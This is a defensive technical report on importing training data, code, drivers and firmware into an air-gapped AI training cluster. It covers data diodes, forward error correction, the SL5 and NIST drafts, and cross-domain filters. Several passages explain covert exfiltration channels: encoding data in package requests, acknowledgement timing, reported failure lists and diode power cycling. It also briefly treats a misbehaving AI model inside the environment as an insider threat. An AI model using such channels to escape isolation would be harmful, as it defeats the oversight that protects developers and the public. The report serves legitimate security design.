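# Bringing training data, code and software updates into an isolated AI training environment

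## What has to cross the boundary, and what can go wrong

An isolated training environment is a group of computers on which a developer trains AI models without any ordinary network connection to outside systems. Like any large AI data centre, it has racks of accelerators (graphics processors, or GPUs, and similar chips that do the arithmetic of training), fast links between them, a great deal of storage, and software that assigns jobs to machines. The strictest version has an air gap, which means there is no network connection at all and data crosses only on media that someone carries. Other versions allow a special device at the boundary, such as a data diode, whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. Here, "inside" means within the isolated environment and "outside" means everything else.

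*Securing Intelligence* (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommends isolated AI systems for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure, largely because a cloud provider can see whatever its customers type. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, worry instead that a hostile state might steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its capabilities, or sabotage its training. The more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked a national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage of AI assets as the most important priority in the field. Their ranking supports a government policy and doesn't endorse air gaps, but it does show that they are worried about these threats.

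The usual scale for such threats comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND that defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Security Level 1 (SL1) stops amateurs at best, according to a speaker in the FAR.AI talk *Security*. SL2 is standard industry practice without blind spots. SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders, and SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state groups. SL5 should plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the few most capable states. At that level, RAND wants all weights that are not in production use kept on a completely isolated network. It judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

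The SL5 Task Force, in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, agrees that current best practice falls short. This non-profit group of security staff, engineers and officials wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 at short notice. Its first draft standard is Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The named contributors include security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI, but according to the acknowledgements, being named does not imply endorsement.

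RAND's report covers only theft and leaves out data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that give a model behaviour of the attacker's choosing. This omission matters for imports because a saboteur may only need to get a file inside, while a thief still has to use that file to reach the weights.

An isolated training environment still needs imports. *An Isolated Network for Research* (Bishop and Heberlein, 1996) describes a network for studying vulnerabilities and attack tools, where the rules that kept it isolated conflicted with the need to bring in data from the internet. A training cluster has the same conflict on a larger scale, because very little of what runs on it originates there. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists the typical software: vendor toolkits such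 as Nvidia's CUDA, libraries such as PyTorch, Megatron Core and DeepSpeed, and the job managers Slurm and Kubernetes. All of this software comes from outside and keeps changing. The training data often comes from public websites or commercial aggregators.

### An inventory of inbound material

The sizes and frequencies below are rough planning estimates, except for the 10-terabyte figure, which is a 2023 rumour about GPT-4 that RAND repeats. A site should replace them with its own figures early, because the kind of link it needs depends on them.

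| Material | Typical size | How often | Urgency | Does it execute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Terabytes and up; GPT-4's reportedly exceeded 10 TB | In bulk before a run, then top-ups | Low; a delay postpones a run | No, but it shapes the model |
| Python and conda packages (ready-made software libraries) | Kilobytes to about 1 GB each; hundreds of packages | Weekly, or daily in active research | Medium; high for a security fix | Yes, sometimes during installation |
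| Containers (programs bundled with everything they need to run) | 1–20 GB each | Monthly, or with each framework release | Medium | Yes |
| Source code | Kilobytes to a few GB | Daily | Medium | Yes, once someone builds or runs it |
| Drivers (software that lets the operating system use a device) | Hundreds of MB; several GB with CUDA libraries | Monthly to quarterly | High after a security bulletin | Yes, with operating-system privileges |
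| Firmware (software stored on the device itself) | Megabytes per part; up to about 1 GB per server bundle | A few times a year | Usually low, occasionally very high | Yes, beneath the operating system |
| Malware signatures (patterns for recognising known malicious files) | Tens to hundreds of MB | Daily or more often | High; they age within days | Mostly no; some scanners accept small programs as signatures |
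| Vulnerability lists (catalogues of known flaws) | Hundreds of MB in full; a few MB for daily changes | Daily | High | No |

Teams that start from an openly released model must also import its weights, which can run to hundreds of gigabytes. Files in some model formats can run code when a program loads them, so weights are not always passive data.

An import's size is a poor guide to its danger. Training data makes up nearly all the bytes and can usually wait a week. Firmware is a tiny share, yet Guo and Tomlinson rank threats to its integrity among the most significant that an AI data centre faces, because it runs with high privileges and survives a reinstallation of the operating system. A single import procedure for everything would therefore either check training data too heavily or check firmware too lightly.

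The last column also needs careful reading, because a file that does not execute is still read by a program, and a malformed file can exploit a flaw in that program. Training data can also do harm through what the model learns from it. Thiergart and colleagues even class poisoned training data as malicious code, which makes it subject to the same obligations to scan, quarantine and raise alerts as a virus.

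### Three failures

Most of what can go wrong with an import falls into three categories. The first is that harmful content gets in, such as a backdoored package, a malicious document or a poisoned dataset. An air gap alone doesn't prevent this, because the operator chooses to bring the content in. RAND's catalogue of 38 ways to steal weights includes supply-chain attacks and digital access to air-gapped networks.

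A second failure is that the inbound path carries data out. Many ordinary transfer methods need traffic in both directions. For example, a computer requesting a software package sends out the package's name, and someone inside could hide information in a series of these names. In 2026, an internal package proxy at OpenAI, a server meant to fetch software on request, became a route to the internet. A disk used to bring data in can also carry data out if it leaves the environment again.

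How much a leak matters depends on what the attacker wants. A hidden return channel of one kilobit per second would take roughly 250 years to move a terabyte of weights, but less than seven minutes to move a 50-kilobyte design note. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, some of which a person can pass on in a brief conversation, so the second case deserves attention. A cap on outbound bandwidth protects weights well but does very little to protect such insights.

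Third, needed updates arrive too late. The first item in RAND's catalogue is exploiting flaws that already have a patch, and RAND calls for very frequent software updates from SL3 upwards. Guo and Tomlinson report that the average time from when a flaw is disclosed to when it is first confirmed to be exploited has fallen "by more than 1,000 since 2018". They don't give a unit, so the size of the drop is unclear.

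Isolation makes this third failure less dangerous, because an attacker who needs a network connection to reach an unpatched server cannot get one. But it gives no such protection against an insider, malicious code that came in with an earlier import, or an AI model that misbehaves inside the environment, which Thiergart and colleagues count as a form of insider threat. The remedies for the first and third failures also conflict, since a flaw stays open while its patch is being inspected. Someone has to decide in advance which updates can go ahead of others and which checks they can skip.

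### Digests, signatures and staging

Almost every step of an import uses two cryptographic tools. One is the digest, a short value that a computer calculates from a file with a cryptographic hash function. For example, the common hash function SHA-256 turns a file containing only the five letters "hello" into 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba. If the first letter is capitalised, the digest begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the old one. Changing one letter in a 10-terabyte file has the same effect, and nobody knows a practical method of making two different files with the same SHA-256 digest.

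Suppose a team wants to bring in a new GPU driver. It downloads the file to the staging area, a set of separate machines outside the boundary that hold inbound material until it passes its checks. There the team calculates the file's digest and compares it with the one on the vendor's website. It scans and tests the driver, records the approval next to the digest, and transfers the file. A machine inside then calculates the digest again. If the values differ, something damaged or altered the file on the way. If a file inside has a digest that matches no staging record, someone has bypassed the procedure.

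Comparing digests will not reveal a tampered driver if an intruder controls the vendor's website, because the intruder can replace the published digest too. A digital signature can reveal the substitution. The vendor creates it by combining the digest with a private key that only the vendor holds, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file. An intruder who controls only the website cannot forge that signature. But the team must already have obtained the public key by a route the intruder did not control, or the intruder could have replaced the key as well.

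A valid signature shows that a file was signed with a particular key and has not changed since, but not that the file is safe. The signature will still verify if a thief signed the file with a stolen key, if an attacker slipped code into the vendor's product before the vendor signed it, or if the file is last year's driver with a flaw that is now widely known. Web-scraped training data rarely has a signature, so the importing team can only calculate digests when it collects the data. The team can use these to detect later tampering, but not anything planted on the web page beforehand.

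### What the SL5 draft asks of imports

The SL5 draft (version 0.1, March 2026) is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security controls. An overlay adds guidance and fills in blanks that the catalogue leaves to each organisation. This partial version covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and Thiergart and colleagues plan to map the rest in later versions. Much of the text repeats NIST's wording, so readers have to distinguish the catalogue's general discussion from the SL5 requirements.

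Those requirements assume an adversary comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Control SC-7 of the draft therefore forbids external network connections to the "SL5 Network", where a company develops, trains and internally runs its models. Within that network, "Weight Enclaves" hold the systems with direct access to the most sensitive weights.

An inbound file would first arrive in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems (AC-4). Automated tools would then screen it for adversarial content, meaning poisoning attempts, jailbreaks (inputs that bypass a model's restrictions) and inputs that mislead a model (AC-4(15)). They would screen anything an AI model might take in, including code and configuration files as well as datasets. A file that passes may go inside. One that a tool flags or cannot process would go into quarantine for human review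 (AC-4(9)). The company would also record which detector version screened which data, so that it can rescan old imports when the detector improves.

Code bound for a Weight Enclave must also pass testing and be cryptographically signed before deployment (CM-7(5)), and the accelerators themselves must reject unsigned code (SI-7(15)). In the wider SL5 Network, code without full human review may run in confined environments with limited privileges, so that research can keep moving.

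According to the draft's opening summary, all external data must wait for automated detection and human review. But the control itself requires human review only for quarantined data, and allows a company to examine a sample if there is too much to review in full. A poisoned file that the detector misses therefore never reaches a person. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is insufficient against sophisticated adversaries, and they list the problem as an open question. The physical separation of the staging area is the stronger part of the scheme.

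The draft does not name a device that may carry imports across the boundary. AC-4 refers only to "transfer mechanisms" that enforce the screening. One-way hardware and high-assurance guards (filtering gateways between networks of different sensitivity) appear only in the passages from NIST's catalogue. The draft requires encrypted physical media for transfers that exceed a Weight Enclave's outbound bandwidth limit, but that rule does not cover imports. Carried disks would seem to satisfy the ban on external connections. It is unclear whether a data diode from the staging area would, since it is still a link, even though data can cross it in only one direction. Version 0.1 also adds no deadline for bringing a patch inside.

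### How NIST's SP 800-239 compares

The NIST draft by Guo and Tomlinson, SP 800-239, was published in July 2026 and was open to public comment until 25 September. It describes a different kind of facility, an AI data centre with an "access zone" that faces outside networks. A data transfer node in this zone moves data at high speed in both directions, sometimes as a continuous stream. Guo and Tomlinson call for monitoring and logging at that node, and add that some high-security sites can limit the rate of traffic in and out. The draft mentions physical air-gapping once, as something operators sometimes need to keep training sets untainted and legally compliant.

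Guo and Tomlinson offer little advice on updates that an isolated site could follow. They describe the threats from compromised packages, poisoned datasets and malicious firmware, but give no procedure for importing software and no timetable for patching. They also leave the supply chain out of scope, for a related project to cover. Their advice on monitoring, hardware that verifies software before it runs, and human approval of critical actions would still apply inside an isolated environment. The clearest difference between the two drafts is that SP 800-239 calls for monitoring and perhaps throttling a link that the SL5 draft would have the operator remove.

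## Choosing and running a one-way link

A data diode is a permanent connection that can carry data only inward, which makes it a compromise between monitoring an external link and removing it. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) reports that most diodes today protect nuclear power plants and classified government networks. Some commercial models cost more than $100,000, but Story and den Besten built a working diode from about $70 of ordinary network parts. Vendors publish no reliability figures, so tests of this diode are some of the best public evidence on how such links lose data.

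### How the hardware works

An ordinary fibre-optic link usually has two strands of glass. Each end has a light source that feeds one strand and a detector that reads the other. A data diode keeps only the inward strand, with a light source at the outside end and a detector at the inside end. The inside end has no light source, so a computer there cannot send light back. Malicious software cannot change this because no setting controls it.

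*Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode Security Target* (van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh, 2023) describes a commercial one-way link. A security target is the document in which a vendor sets out what evaluators should check. The Fort Fox diode is a single aluminium box. A detector turns incoming light into an electrical signal, and a light source at the far end turns that signal back into light for the isolated network. The port facing that network has no detector. The box has no firmware, memory or programmable logic, so an attacker has no code to alter.

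The port facing outside has two fibres, one in each direction, because network equipment normally needs to receive light before it will treat a link as working. Story and den Besten had the same problem with their home-built diode, made from two cheap copper-to-fibre converters. They solved it with an optical splitter that sends part of the sender's light to the receiver and loops the rest back into the sender's own input. They covered the receiving converter's unused transmitter with electrical tape. That transmitter still works, so anyone who removes the tape and plugs in a fibre can create a return path. A purpose-built diode costs more partly because it leaves such parts out.

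### One file, step by step

Most downloads use TCP, a protocol that cannot cross a diode. A TCP sender first requests a connection and waits for a reply. The request would reach the computer inside, but the reply has no way out, so the sender would retry and then give up. Even without this opening exchange, the transfer would soon stall, because TCP sends only a limited amount of data before it needs an acknowledgement.

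The usual solution is to put a proxy server on each side. Suppose that a 3-gigabyte container has passed its checks in the staging area:

1. A staging machine calculates the container's digest and copies the file to the sending server. Both machines are outside, so TCP works normally.
2. The sending server cuts the file into numbered packets. It adds the file's name, size and digest, along with some redundant data for repairs.
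3. It transmits the packets with UDP, a simpler protocol that waits for no answer. An administrator has already entered the receiving server's hardware address by hand, because the usual method of finding it (the Address Resolution Protocol, or ARP) also needs a reply.
4. The diode passes the light across without storing or examining anything.
5. The receiving server collects the packets in a memory buffer, puts them in order and uses the redundant data to rebuild any that are missing.
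6. It calculates the digest again. If the digest matches, the server passes the container to internal storage over a new TCP connection. Otherwise it sets the file aside and records a failure.

The first TCP connection ends at the sending server and a new one starts at the receiving server. This arrangement, called a protocol break, prevents an outside computer from having a two-way connection with one inside, but it does not change the file's contents unless the site adds a filter.

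Nobody outside learns whether the sixth step succeeded unless a person tells them.

Simple transfer programs may leave out parts of the second step. For example, d9pouces's *Hairgap* explains that the open-source program hairgap sends a file without its name, and describes a library that adds names, whole directories and checksums. A site that writes its own transfer scripts has to add these itself.

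### Making up for missing acknowledgements

Even a tiny loss rate matters for a large training corpus. One petabyte (10^15 bytes) fills about 1.1 × 10^11 packets of 9,000 bytes, which is close to the largest size that Ethernet equipment commonly accepts. If one packet in 10^9 is lost, about 111 go missing, with only 1 megabyte of data between them. If the petabyte travels as a single file, its digest will not match and the whole transfer fails. If the sender divides it into a million files of 1 gigabyte, at most 111 files fail, and resending them adds about 0.01 per cent to the original traffic.

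Packets get lost on a direct cable mostly because the receiving program is too slow. Story and den Besten sent terabytes through their diode and traced 99.99 per cent of the losses on Linux to an overflowing receive buffer. The default buffer of 213 kilobytes holds less than 2 milliseconds of traffic at 1 gigabit per second, so a brief pause to write to disk can overflow it. The remaining losses, about one packet in 5 × 10^7, had no clear cause. At that rate, a petabyte transfer in 9,000-byte packets would still lose about 2,200 of them.

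The first remedy is therefore a receiver that can keep up with the incoming data. It should read from the network and write to disk in separate threads (tasks that a program runs at the same time). Administrators can also enlarge its buffer. *Tweaking parameters*, part of the manual for a transfer program from France's national cybersecurity agency (ANSSI), recommends about 97.5 megabytes, which holds roughly 0.8 seconds of traffic at 1 gigabit per second. If the disks are slower than the link on average, any buffer will eventually fill, so the sender also needs a rate limit.

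Lowering the data rate can make transfers less reliable. With a test program that read and wrote in the same thread, Story and den Besten completed 99.6 per cent of transfers at full speed but only 33 per cent at 500 megabits per second. When reading and writing ran in separate threads, the lower rate was more reliable. A site should test several rates with its own software.

Repetition is the simplest form of redundancy, but it doubles the traffic. If packets were lost independently at a rate of one in 10^9, sending every packet twice would reduce the expected loss in a petabyte transfer to about 10^-7 packets. Real losses come in bursts, however, and a burst can destroy both copies of a packet if they are sent close together. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, therefore sends 100 packets and then the same 100 again, which protects against a burst of up to 100.

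Forward error correction usually needs less extra data than repeated transmission. Suppose two packets hold the numbers 5 and 8. If the sender adds a third packet holding their sum, 13, the receiver can work out either number if it is lost. Reed-Solomon codes extend this idea. The sender calculates m repair packets from k data packets, and the receiver can recover the data from any k of the k + m packets. UDPcast, an open-source program for sending files to many machines, uses a code of this kind. One of its settings adds 32 repair packets to each group of 128 data packets, so the receiver can recover the data after losing any 32 packets in the group. UDPcast also interleaves eight such groups, which spreads a burst of lost packets across them.

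Fountain codes work on larger blocks and can produce as many repair packets as the sender wants. RaptorQ is the best-known example. The IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, specifies that a RaptorQ receiver can recover a block from almost any set of packets slightly larger than the original number. On an ordinary network, the sender could keep producing repair packets until the receiver reported that it had enough, but a diode blocks such reports, so the operator has to choose the amount in advance.

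### How the open programs performed

Story and den Besten tested several programs on two small Linux computers. They ran 10,000 transfers of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) at each setting and counted a transfer as a success only if the checksums matched.

| Program and protection | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| netcat, a general networking tool, with no protection | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
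| UDPcast, no error correction, no rate limit | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, 32 repair packets per 128, 750 Mbit/s limit | 100% | 3.98 s |
| lidi, 2% repair data (its default) | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi, 50% repair data | 100% | 1.61 s |
| pydiode, one copy, no rate limit | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode, two copies, no rate limit | 100% | 2.35 s |

The program lidi, from the French agency ANSSI, uses RaptorQ. It was the fastest reliable choice, but it needed far more repair data than its default of 2 per cent. A default block fills about 500 packets, so 2 per cent gives about 10 repair packets, while the transfers that failed at that setting had lost a median of 57 packets. If most of the packets lost in a burst belong to one block, 10 repair packets cannot replace them.

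These results come from one pair of machines with the small default buffer. A 100 per cent success rate over 10,000 trials is also consistent with a true failure rate as high as 0.03 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). A petabyte takes 8 million such transfers, so up to 2,400 of them could fail. Even a well-tuned link therefore needs a digest for each file and a plan for resending files that fail.

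Program size matters as well as speed, because a smaller program is easier to check for flaws. The receiving program reads whatever arrives from outside, so an attacker could exploit a flaw in it without ever getting a reply. Story and den Besten counted 1,887 lines of Python in pydiode, 7,709 lines of C in UDPcast and 3,592 lines of Rust in lidi, but lidi also relies on 887,355 lines of other people's code. A company's lawyers may also want to consider Qualcomm's many patents related to RaptorQ.

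ANSSI's *Command line parameters* tells users to set the same block and repair sizes on both ends of lidi, but the defaults have changed between versions. An administrator can easily upgrade one server and forget the other, because they are on opposite sides of the boundary. If every transfer starts to fail after an upgrade, mismatched settings are a likely cause.

### What an inbound diode guarantees

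If installed as its documentation requires, an inbound diode guarantees that no data leaves the environment over that link, even if an attacker controls every computer inside. It gives stronger assurance against theft of model weights or research secrets than any software filter can, because the guarantee does not depend on bug-free software.

A data diode does not guarantee that inbound data is harmless. The German Federal Office for Information Security's certification report on a diode from the Danish company Arbit states that data leaves the device "without further processing" (BSI, 2026). A poisoned dataset or a backdoored driver therefore arrives intact. Once inside, malicious code cannot send stolen data out through the diode or receive a reply, but it can still corrupt a training run, delete files or wait until a preset date to act. The attacker can also send it new instructions in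 later imports.

Two classic models of computer security treat secrecy and integrity separately. The Bell-LaPadula model of 1973 protects secrets by stopping information from leaving a confidential system. Kenneth Biba's model protects integrity by stopping a trusted system from receiving information from a less trusted one. An inbound diode enforces the Bell-LaPadula rule but breaks Biba's by design. Other diodes point outward, for example to send readings from a power plant while blocking commands from the internet. Their record of stopping attacks on plant equipment is not evidence that an inbound diode will keep malware out.

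The certified policy covers only the direction of flow, so it does not guarantee delivery either. Arbit (2025) notes in its security target that it makes no promise that data entering the diode will come out at the other end.

### Alternatives to a bare diode

A site that buys only the diode must supply the two servers and their software. A unidirectional gateway includes them and usually keeps copies of outside services on the inside. For example, the sending server may monitor a shared folder in the staging area while the receiving server keeps a copy that users inside can open normally. Arbit (2024) lists folder mirroring, email, file transfer and time synchronisation among the services its product carries. OPC Foundation's *MetaDefender Optical Diode* (2026), an entry in an industrial-software catalogue, describes a similar pair of servers joined by an optical link.

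Replication works well for material that someone outside can choose and push, but poorly for interactive requests. A programmer inside who lacks a software library cannot request it from an outside server through the gateway, so someone must import it beforehand.

| Option | What can travel back out | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare diode | Nothing | Cheap; easy to inspect | The site maintains its own transfer software |
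| Unidirectional gateway | Nothing | Ready-made copies of folders, mail and time signals; vendor support | Expensive; proprietary software on both servers |
| Firewall set to one direction | Replies, acknowledgements and anything hidden in them | Ordinary downloads work; no special hardware | A software flaw or changed rule can open it fully |
| Carried media | Whatever is on a disk that leaves | No permanent connection; suits very large volumes | Slow for daily updates; infected or altered devices |

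A "one-direction" firewall rule normally lets only one side open a connection, but once the connection is open, packets flow both ways. An administrator can block every reply, but an attacker may be able to change that rule because it is enforced in software. A firewall can protect the servers next to a diode, but it does not guarantee one-way flow as the diode does.

A diode or gateway makes most sense for small, frequent imports such as malware signatures and security patches, which lose value while they wait for a courier. Carried disks are still sensible for occasional bulk data, and they comply more clearly than a diode or gateway with the SL5 draft's ban on external connections.

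### Speeds and certificates

Among the diodes described here that have a published Common Criteria certificate, the fastest run at 10 gigabits per second, so transferring a petabyte takes at least nine days. Common Criteria is an international scheme for evaluating security products. Its Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly the evaluators examined a product's claims, not how much protection the product gives. EAL7, the highest, requires a formally verified design, which is much easier to achieve for a device with one function and no firmware than for a server. A plus sign after the level means that the vendor added further requirements.

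| Product | Stated speed | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Fox Hardware Data Diode | 1 or 10 Gbit/s | EAL7+, certified by TÜV Rheinland Nederland |
| Arbit Data Diode 10 GbE | 10 Gbit/s | EAL7+, certified by BSI; valid until 18 February 2031 |
| Owl Talon Torrent | Up to 100 Gbit/s (vendor's figure) | US government validation, according to the vendor |
| Patton QSFX-100DD | 100 Gbit/s over four channels (vendor's figure) | No Common Criteria level given in the announcement |

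International recognition of these certificates stops below the highest levels. The testing company TÜV Informationstechnik evaluated the Arbit diode at EAL7 and BSI issued the certificate, but other European signatories recognise it only up to EAL4, and signatories to the wider international agreement only up to EAL2. A buyer in another country can read the full report but should not assume that its own government accepts the EAL7 rating. In its brochure, Arbit (2026) also claims accreditation for NATO and EU top-secret use.

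The certificate for Arbit's product covers a small hardware module that plugs into the receiving equipment, but not the two servers or their transfer software, where most of the packet loss and exploitable flaws would arise. A buyer should ask for test results on the complete gateway and for the exact product version on the certificate. BSI's certificate holds only if the product is installed as specified, and the vendor must hand over the sealed module in person.

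Owl Cyber Defense's *U.S. Government Verifies Owl Talon Torrent™ as Approved Protocol Filtering Diode* (2026) describes 100-gigabit hardware that checks and rebuilds the protocol as data crosses. According to its data sheet (Owl Cyber Defense, 2025), the hardware uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers configure after manufacture. The design can reject malformed traffic that a plain optical diode would pass, but it is harder to evaluate than a box with no programmable logic.

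A site may also be unable to reach the advertised speed. Owl Cyber Defense (2025) cautions in its launch statement that performance depends on how efficiently the surrounding system delivers data to the diode. Before paying for 100 gigabits per second, a site should check whether its receiving servers can write to disk and calculate digests at that rate. Patton was taking pre-orders for its module in January 2026, with delivery expected in April.

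### The temptation to add acknowledgements

Engineers have tried for decades to make one-way transfer reliable without opening a return path. Fred Cohen proposed networks built from "digital diodes" in 1988. In 1993, Kang and Moskowitz of the US Naval Research Laboratory designed a compromise, which they described in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*. They started from the problem that sending data to a more secret system is unreliable without acknowledgements, but returning acknowledgements can make the transfer insecure.

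Acknowledgements can leak secrets through their timing. Malicious software on the secret side could answer quickly to signal a 0 and slowly to signal a 1, even if every acknowledgement contained the same text. The Pump sits between the two systems, stores each message before passing it on, and sends its own acknowledgements to the less secret side. *Directed information and the NRL network pump* (Gorantla, Kadloor and colleagues, 2010) explains that the buffering and some random delay obscure the timing signal. The average delay still follows the secret system's pace, so that the sender does not overwhelm it.

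The Pump limits this hidden channel but does not remove it. Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck describe their aim in *The Pump* as minimising the threat. That compromise may suit a message system that must confirm every delivery, but it suits an AI developer less well if the secrets include short technical insights, which even a slow channel can carry.

Operators of ordinary diodes may also be tempted, after enough failed transfers, to install a second diode pointing outward so that the receiving server can report which files to resend. Together, the two diodes form a two-way link. Van Dorsselaer and Wesselingh rule this out in the Fort Fox security target by assuming that every diode between the two networks points in the same direction.

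Even if the reverse diode may send only a list of failed files, an attacker who controls the receiving server can use that list to leak data. By choosing which 111 files out of a million to report, the attacker can encode about 1,600 bits, or 200 bytes, which is enough for six 256-bit encryption keys. The list would look just like the normal losses in the earlier example. With no limit on the number of reported failures, it could carry 125 kilobytes.

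Safer ways to recover lost files take more time or bandwidth. The sender can repeat every batch on a fixed schedule, whether or not anything failed. Or a person inside can ask for a whole batch again, which gives an attacker only one yes-or-no choice per batch. A request for individual files gives the attacker many more choices, even if a person takes the request outside on paper.

### Failures and their signs

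Receiver overrun is the easiest failure to confirm. On Linux, the RcvbufErrors counter rises when packets arrive faster than the program can read them. If it rises during failed transfers, the operator should check the receiving program, its buffer and its disks before the fibre. Sending more repair data may worsen the overrun, because decoding it takes processor time that the receiver needs for reading packets.

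Some failures produce no error message. If every packet of a file is lost, the receiving server has no record that the file was sent. lidi sends a heartbeat, by default every 5 seconds, and the receiver displays a warning after 10 seconds without one. This reveals a dead link but not a missing file. A numbered list of files with their digests, sent every day even when it is empty, makes it possible to detect both a missing file and a day whose list never arrived.

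A program that is still running may also have failed. In the tests by Story and den Besten, lidi's receiver never exited after a failed transfer, and one UDPcast receiver waited for hours until someone ran the sender again. An alarm based on bytes received would catch these failures, which a check that the program is running would miss. Corruption can be even harder to notice. CrabeDeFrance's *Performance and fiability parameters*, the manual for a modified version of lidi, warns that if an operator turns off UDP's checksums to gain speed, RaptorQ can rebuild damaged blocks and pass them on as good ones. A digest of the complete file catches that error.

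Clocks inside the isolated environment drift because they cannot query an outside time server. A typical computer clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses about 1.7 seconds a day, or 10 minutes a year. The first signs are logs that no longer line up and new certificates that computers inside reject as not yet valid. Many gateways carry a time signal inward. The usual correction for the signal's travel time doesn't work over a one-way link, but an error of a few milliseconds rarely matters for logs and certificates. An attacker who controls the signal could turn clocks back to make an expired certificate look valid. A local reference clock removes the need for an imported time signal.

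The most serious failure is a second path around the diode, because transfers keep working and so don't reveal the problem. Such a path is easy to create. In their experiment, Story and den Besten joined their two test computers with an ordinary Ethernet cable for automation and connected both to the campus network for remote management. That was reasonable in a laboratory, but in a production system either connection would defeat the diode. Server management ports, shared storage and backup networks can also create a second path. Someone inside who can remotely switch the diode's power on and off could also use the interruptions to send a signal outside.

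Operators can look for a return path by tracing every cable and port on both servers. They can also try to open a TCP connection across the boundary, which should always fail. If they delete the hand-entered hardware address from the sending server and clear its stored addresses, programs such as lidi and UDPcast should stop sending. If transfers continue, the sending server has probably received the address in a reply from inside.

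## Filtering between networks and getting the filter approved

A data diode controls the direction of a transfer but does not block malicious files. A cross-domain solution, an assessed system that moves data between networks of different sensitivity, also enforces rules on what content may pass. Defence and intelligence agencies are the main users. An AI developer can use such a system to make documents and text much safer to open inside the isolated environment, but it can check very little about what model weights or software will do.

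### What a cross-domain solution adds

The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (Instruction 8540.01, 2015) governs cross domain solutions in the US military and distinguishes three types. A transfer solution moves data between networks. An access solution lets someone use several networks from one device without moving data between them. A multilevel solution stores data of different sensitivities in one system and shows each user only the data they are allowed to see.

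Bringing files inside requires a transfer solution. An access solution can reduce the number of imports because it lets a researcher read public documentation without copying it inside. However, the researcher's keystrokes travel outward and could carry secrets.

A transfer solution can run over a diode or use carried media, according to *Birds of a Feather*, a set of slides from Sandia National Laboratories (Bachicha, 2022). It is more often a combination of general-purpose and specialist components than a single appliance, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2019), a signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency.

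One of the filter's functions is to provide a protocol break, as the two proxy servers beside a diode also do. Nexor's *Secure Delivery of a Payload* warns that an attacker may take over the machine that receives the outside connection and use it to alter the file or attack the next machine, so a protocol break is not enough on its own.

The system also examines each file's contents to determine its type, because anyone can rename a program "notes.txt". It converts the file to a simpler format, and a separate component verifies the result. Finally, it applies release rules. For example, a site could release a file only if it comes from an approved sender, is one of a few allowed types and matches a record in the staging area.

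### The British import pattern

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) set out this approach in its pattern for safely importing data. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* reports that the NCSC is now deprecating the pattern. The replacement guidance describes a longer pipeline of functions that build confidence in data as it moves. The old pattern is still a good introduction because its central idea, transform and then verify, is simple.

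Suppose the staging area receives a daily list of known software flaws. Each record has an identifier such as CVE-2026-12345, a severity score, a date and a description, along with other fields that nobody inside needs. A transformation engine outside writes the four useful fields as plain text, one record per line, and discards everything else. A one-way link then carries the new text to a separate verifier.

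The verifier first checks the syntax. The identifier must consist of "CVE", a four-digit year and a number of at least four digits. The score must be a number with one decimal place, and the description may contain only printable characters, up to a fixed length. The verifier then checks the semantics, or whether the values make sense. A severity score must lie between 0 and 10, and the date cannot fall after the current year. Records that pass both checks enter the isolated environment, and the rest go into quarantine.

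A well-chosen format makes the second check easier. Waterfall Security's *Groundbreaking OT Security Guidance* gives the example of an instruction to heat an industrial drum. If the instruction gives a temperature of 352 °C, the verifier has to determine whether that is safe. If the format only allows a percentage of the safe range, such as 73 per cent, any value that fits it is safe.

A PDF of a research paper is harder to filter, because PDFs can contain scripts, fonts, compressed images and other files. One option is to turn each page into a bitmap, a plain list of pixel colours. At 200 dots per inch, a US letter page is 1,700 by 2,200 pixels, or exactly 11,220,000 bytes at three bytes per pixel. The verifier only has to confirm that each page has the declared dimensions and the right number of bytes, since every byte is a legal colour value. A machine inside the isolated environment can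 then build a new PDF from the pixels.

This is very safe but inconvenient. A 20-page paper grows to about 224 megabytes in transit, and nobody can search or copy its text unless the text travels separately. Commercial products usually keep more of the document. The vendor Everfox says its software extracts a description of a PDF, immediately discards the original and builds a new PDF from the description. For higher security, a site can run extraction and rebuilding on separate systems.

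### Why transformation comes first

Reading a PDF is the dangerous step because a PDF reader is a large program, and an attacker who knows of an unpatched flaw in it may be able to take over the machine that runs it. In the import pattern, a machine outside the boundary therefore reads the PDF and passes only pixels or plain text to the verifier, whose code can then be short and easy to inspect. If verification came first, the verifier would have to read the PDF and would be exposed to the same attack.

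The reverse order would also leave the transformed file unchecked. Microsoft's *Data Transformations & Data Security* warns that transforming data after it has passed a security check may make it unsafe. For example, a filter may reject any file path that contains "../", because those characters can lead out of the intended folder. It would accept "%2e%2e/", but a program that later decodes this text will turn it into "../".

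Verification works best on separate, simpler hardware. Glasswall's *Boost your Hardsec deployments with turbocharged, zero-trust CDR file protection* describes a product in which software transforms the file and an FPGA (a configurable chip also used in some diodes) verifies it. An attacker who takes over the transformation software still cannot rewrite the verifier.

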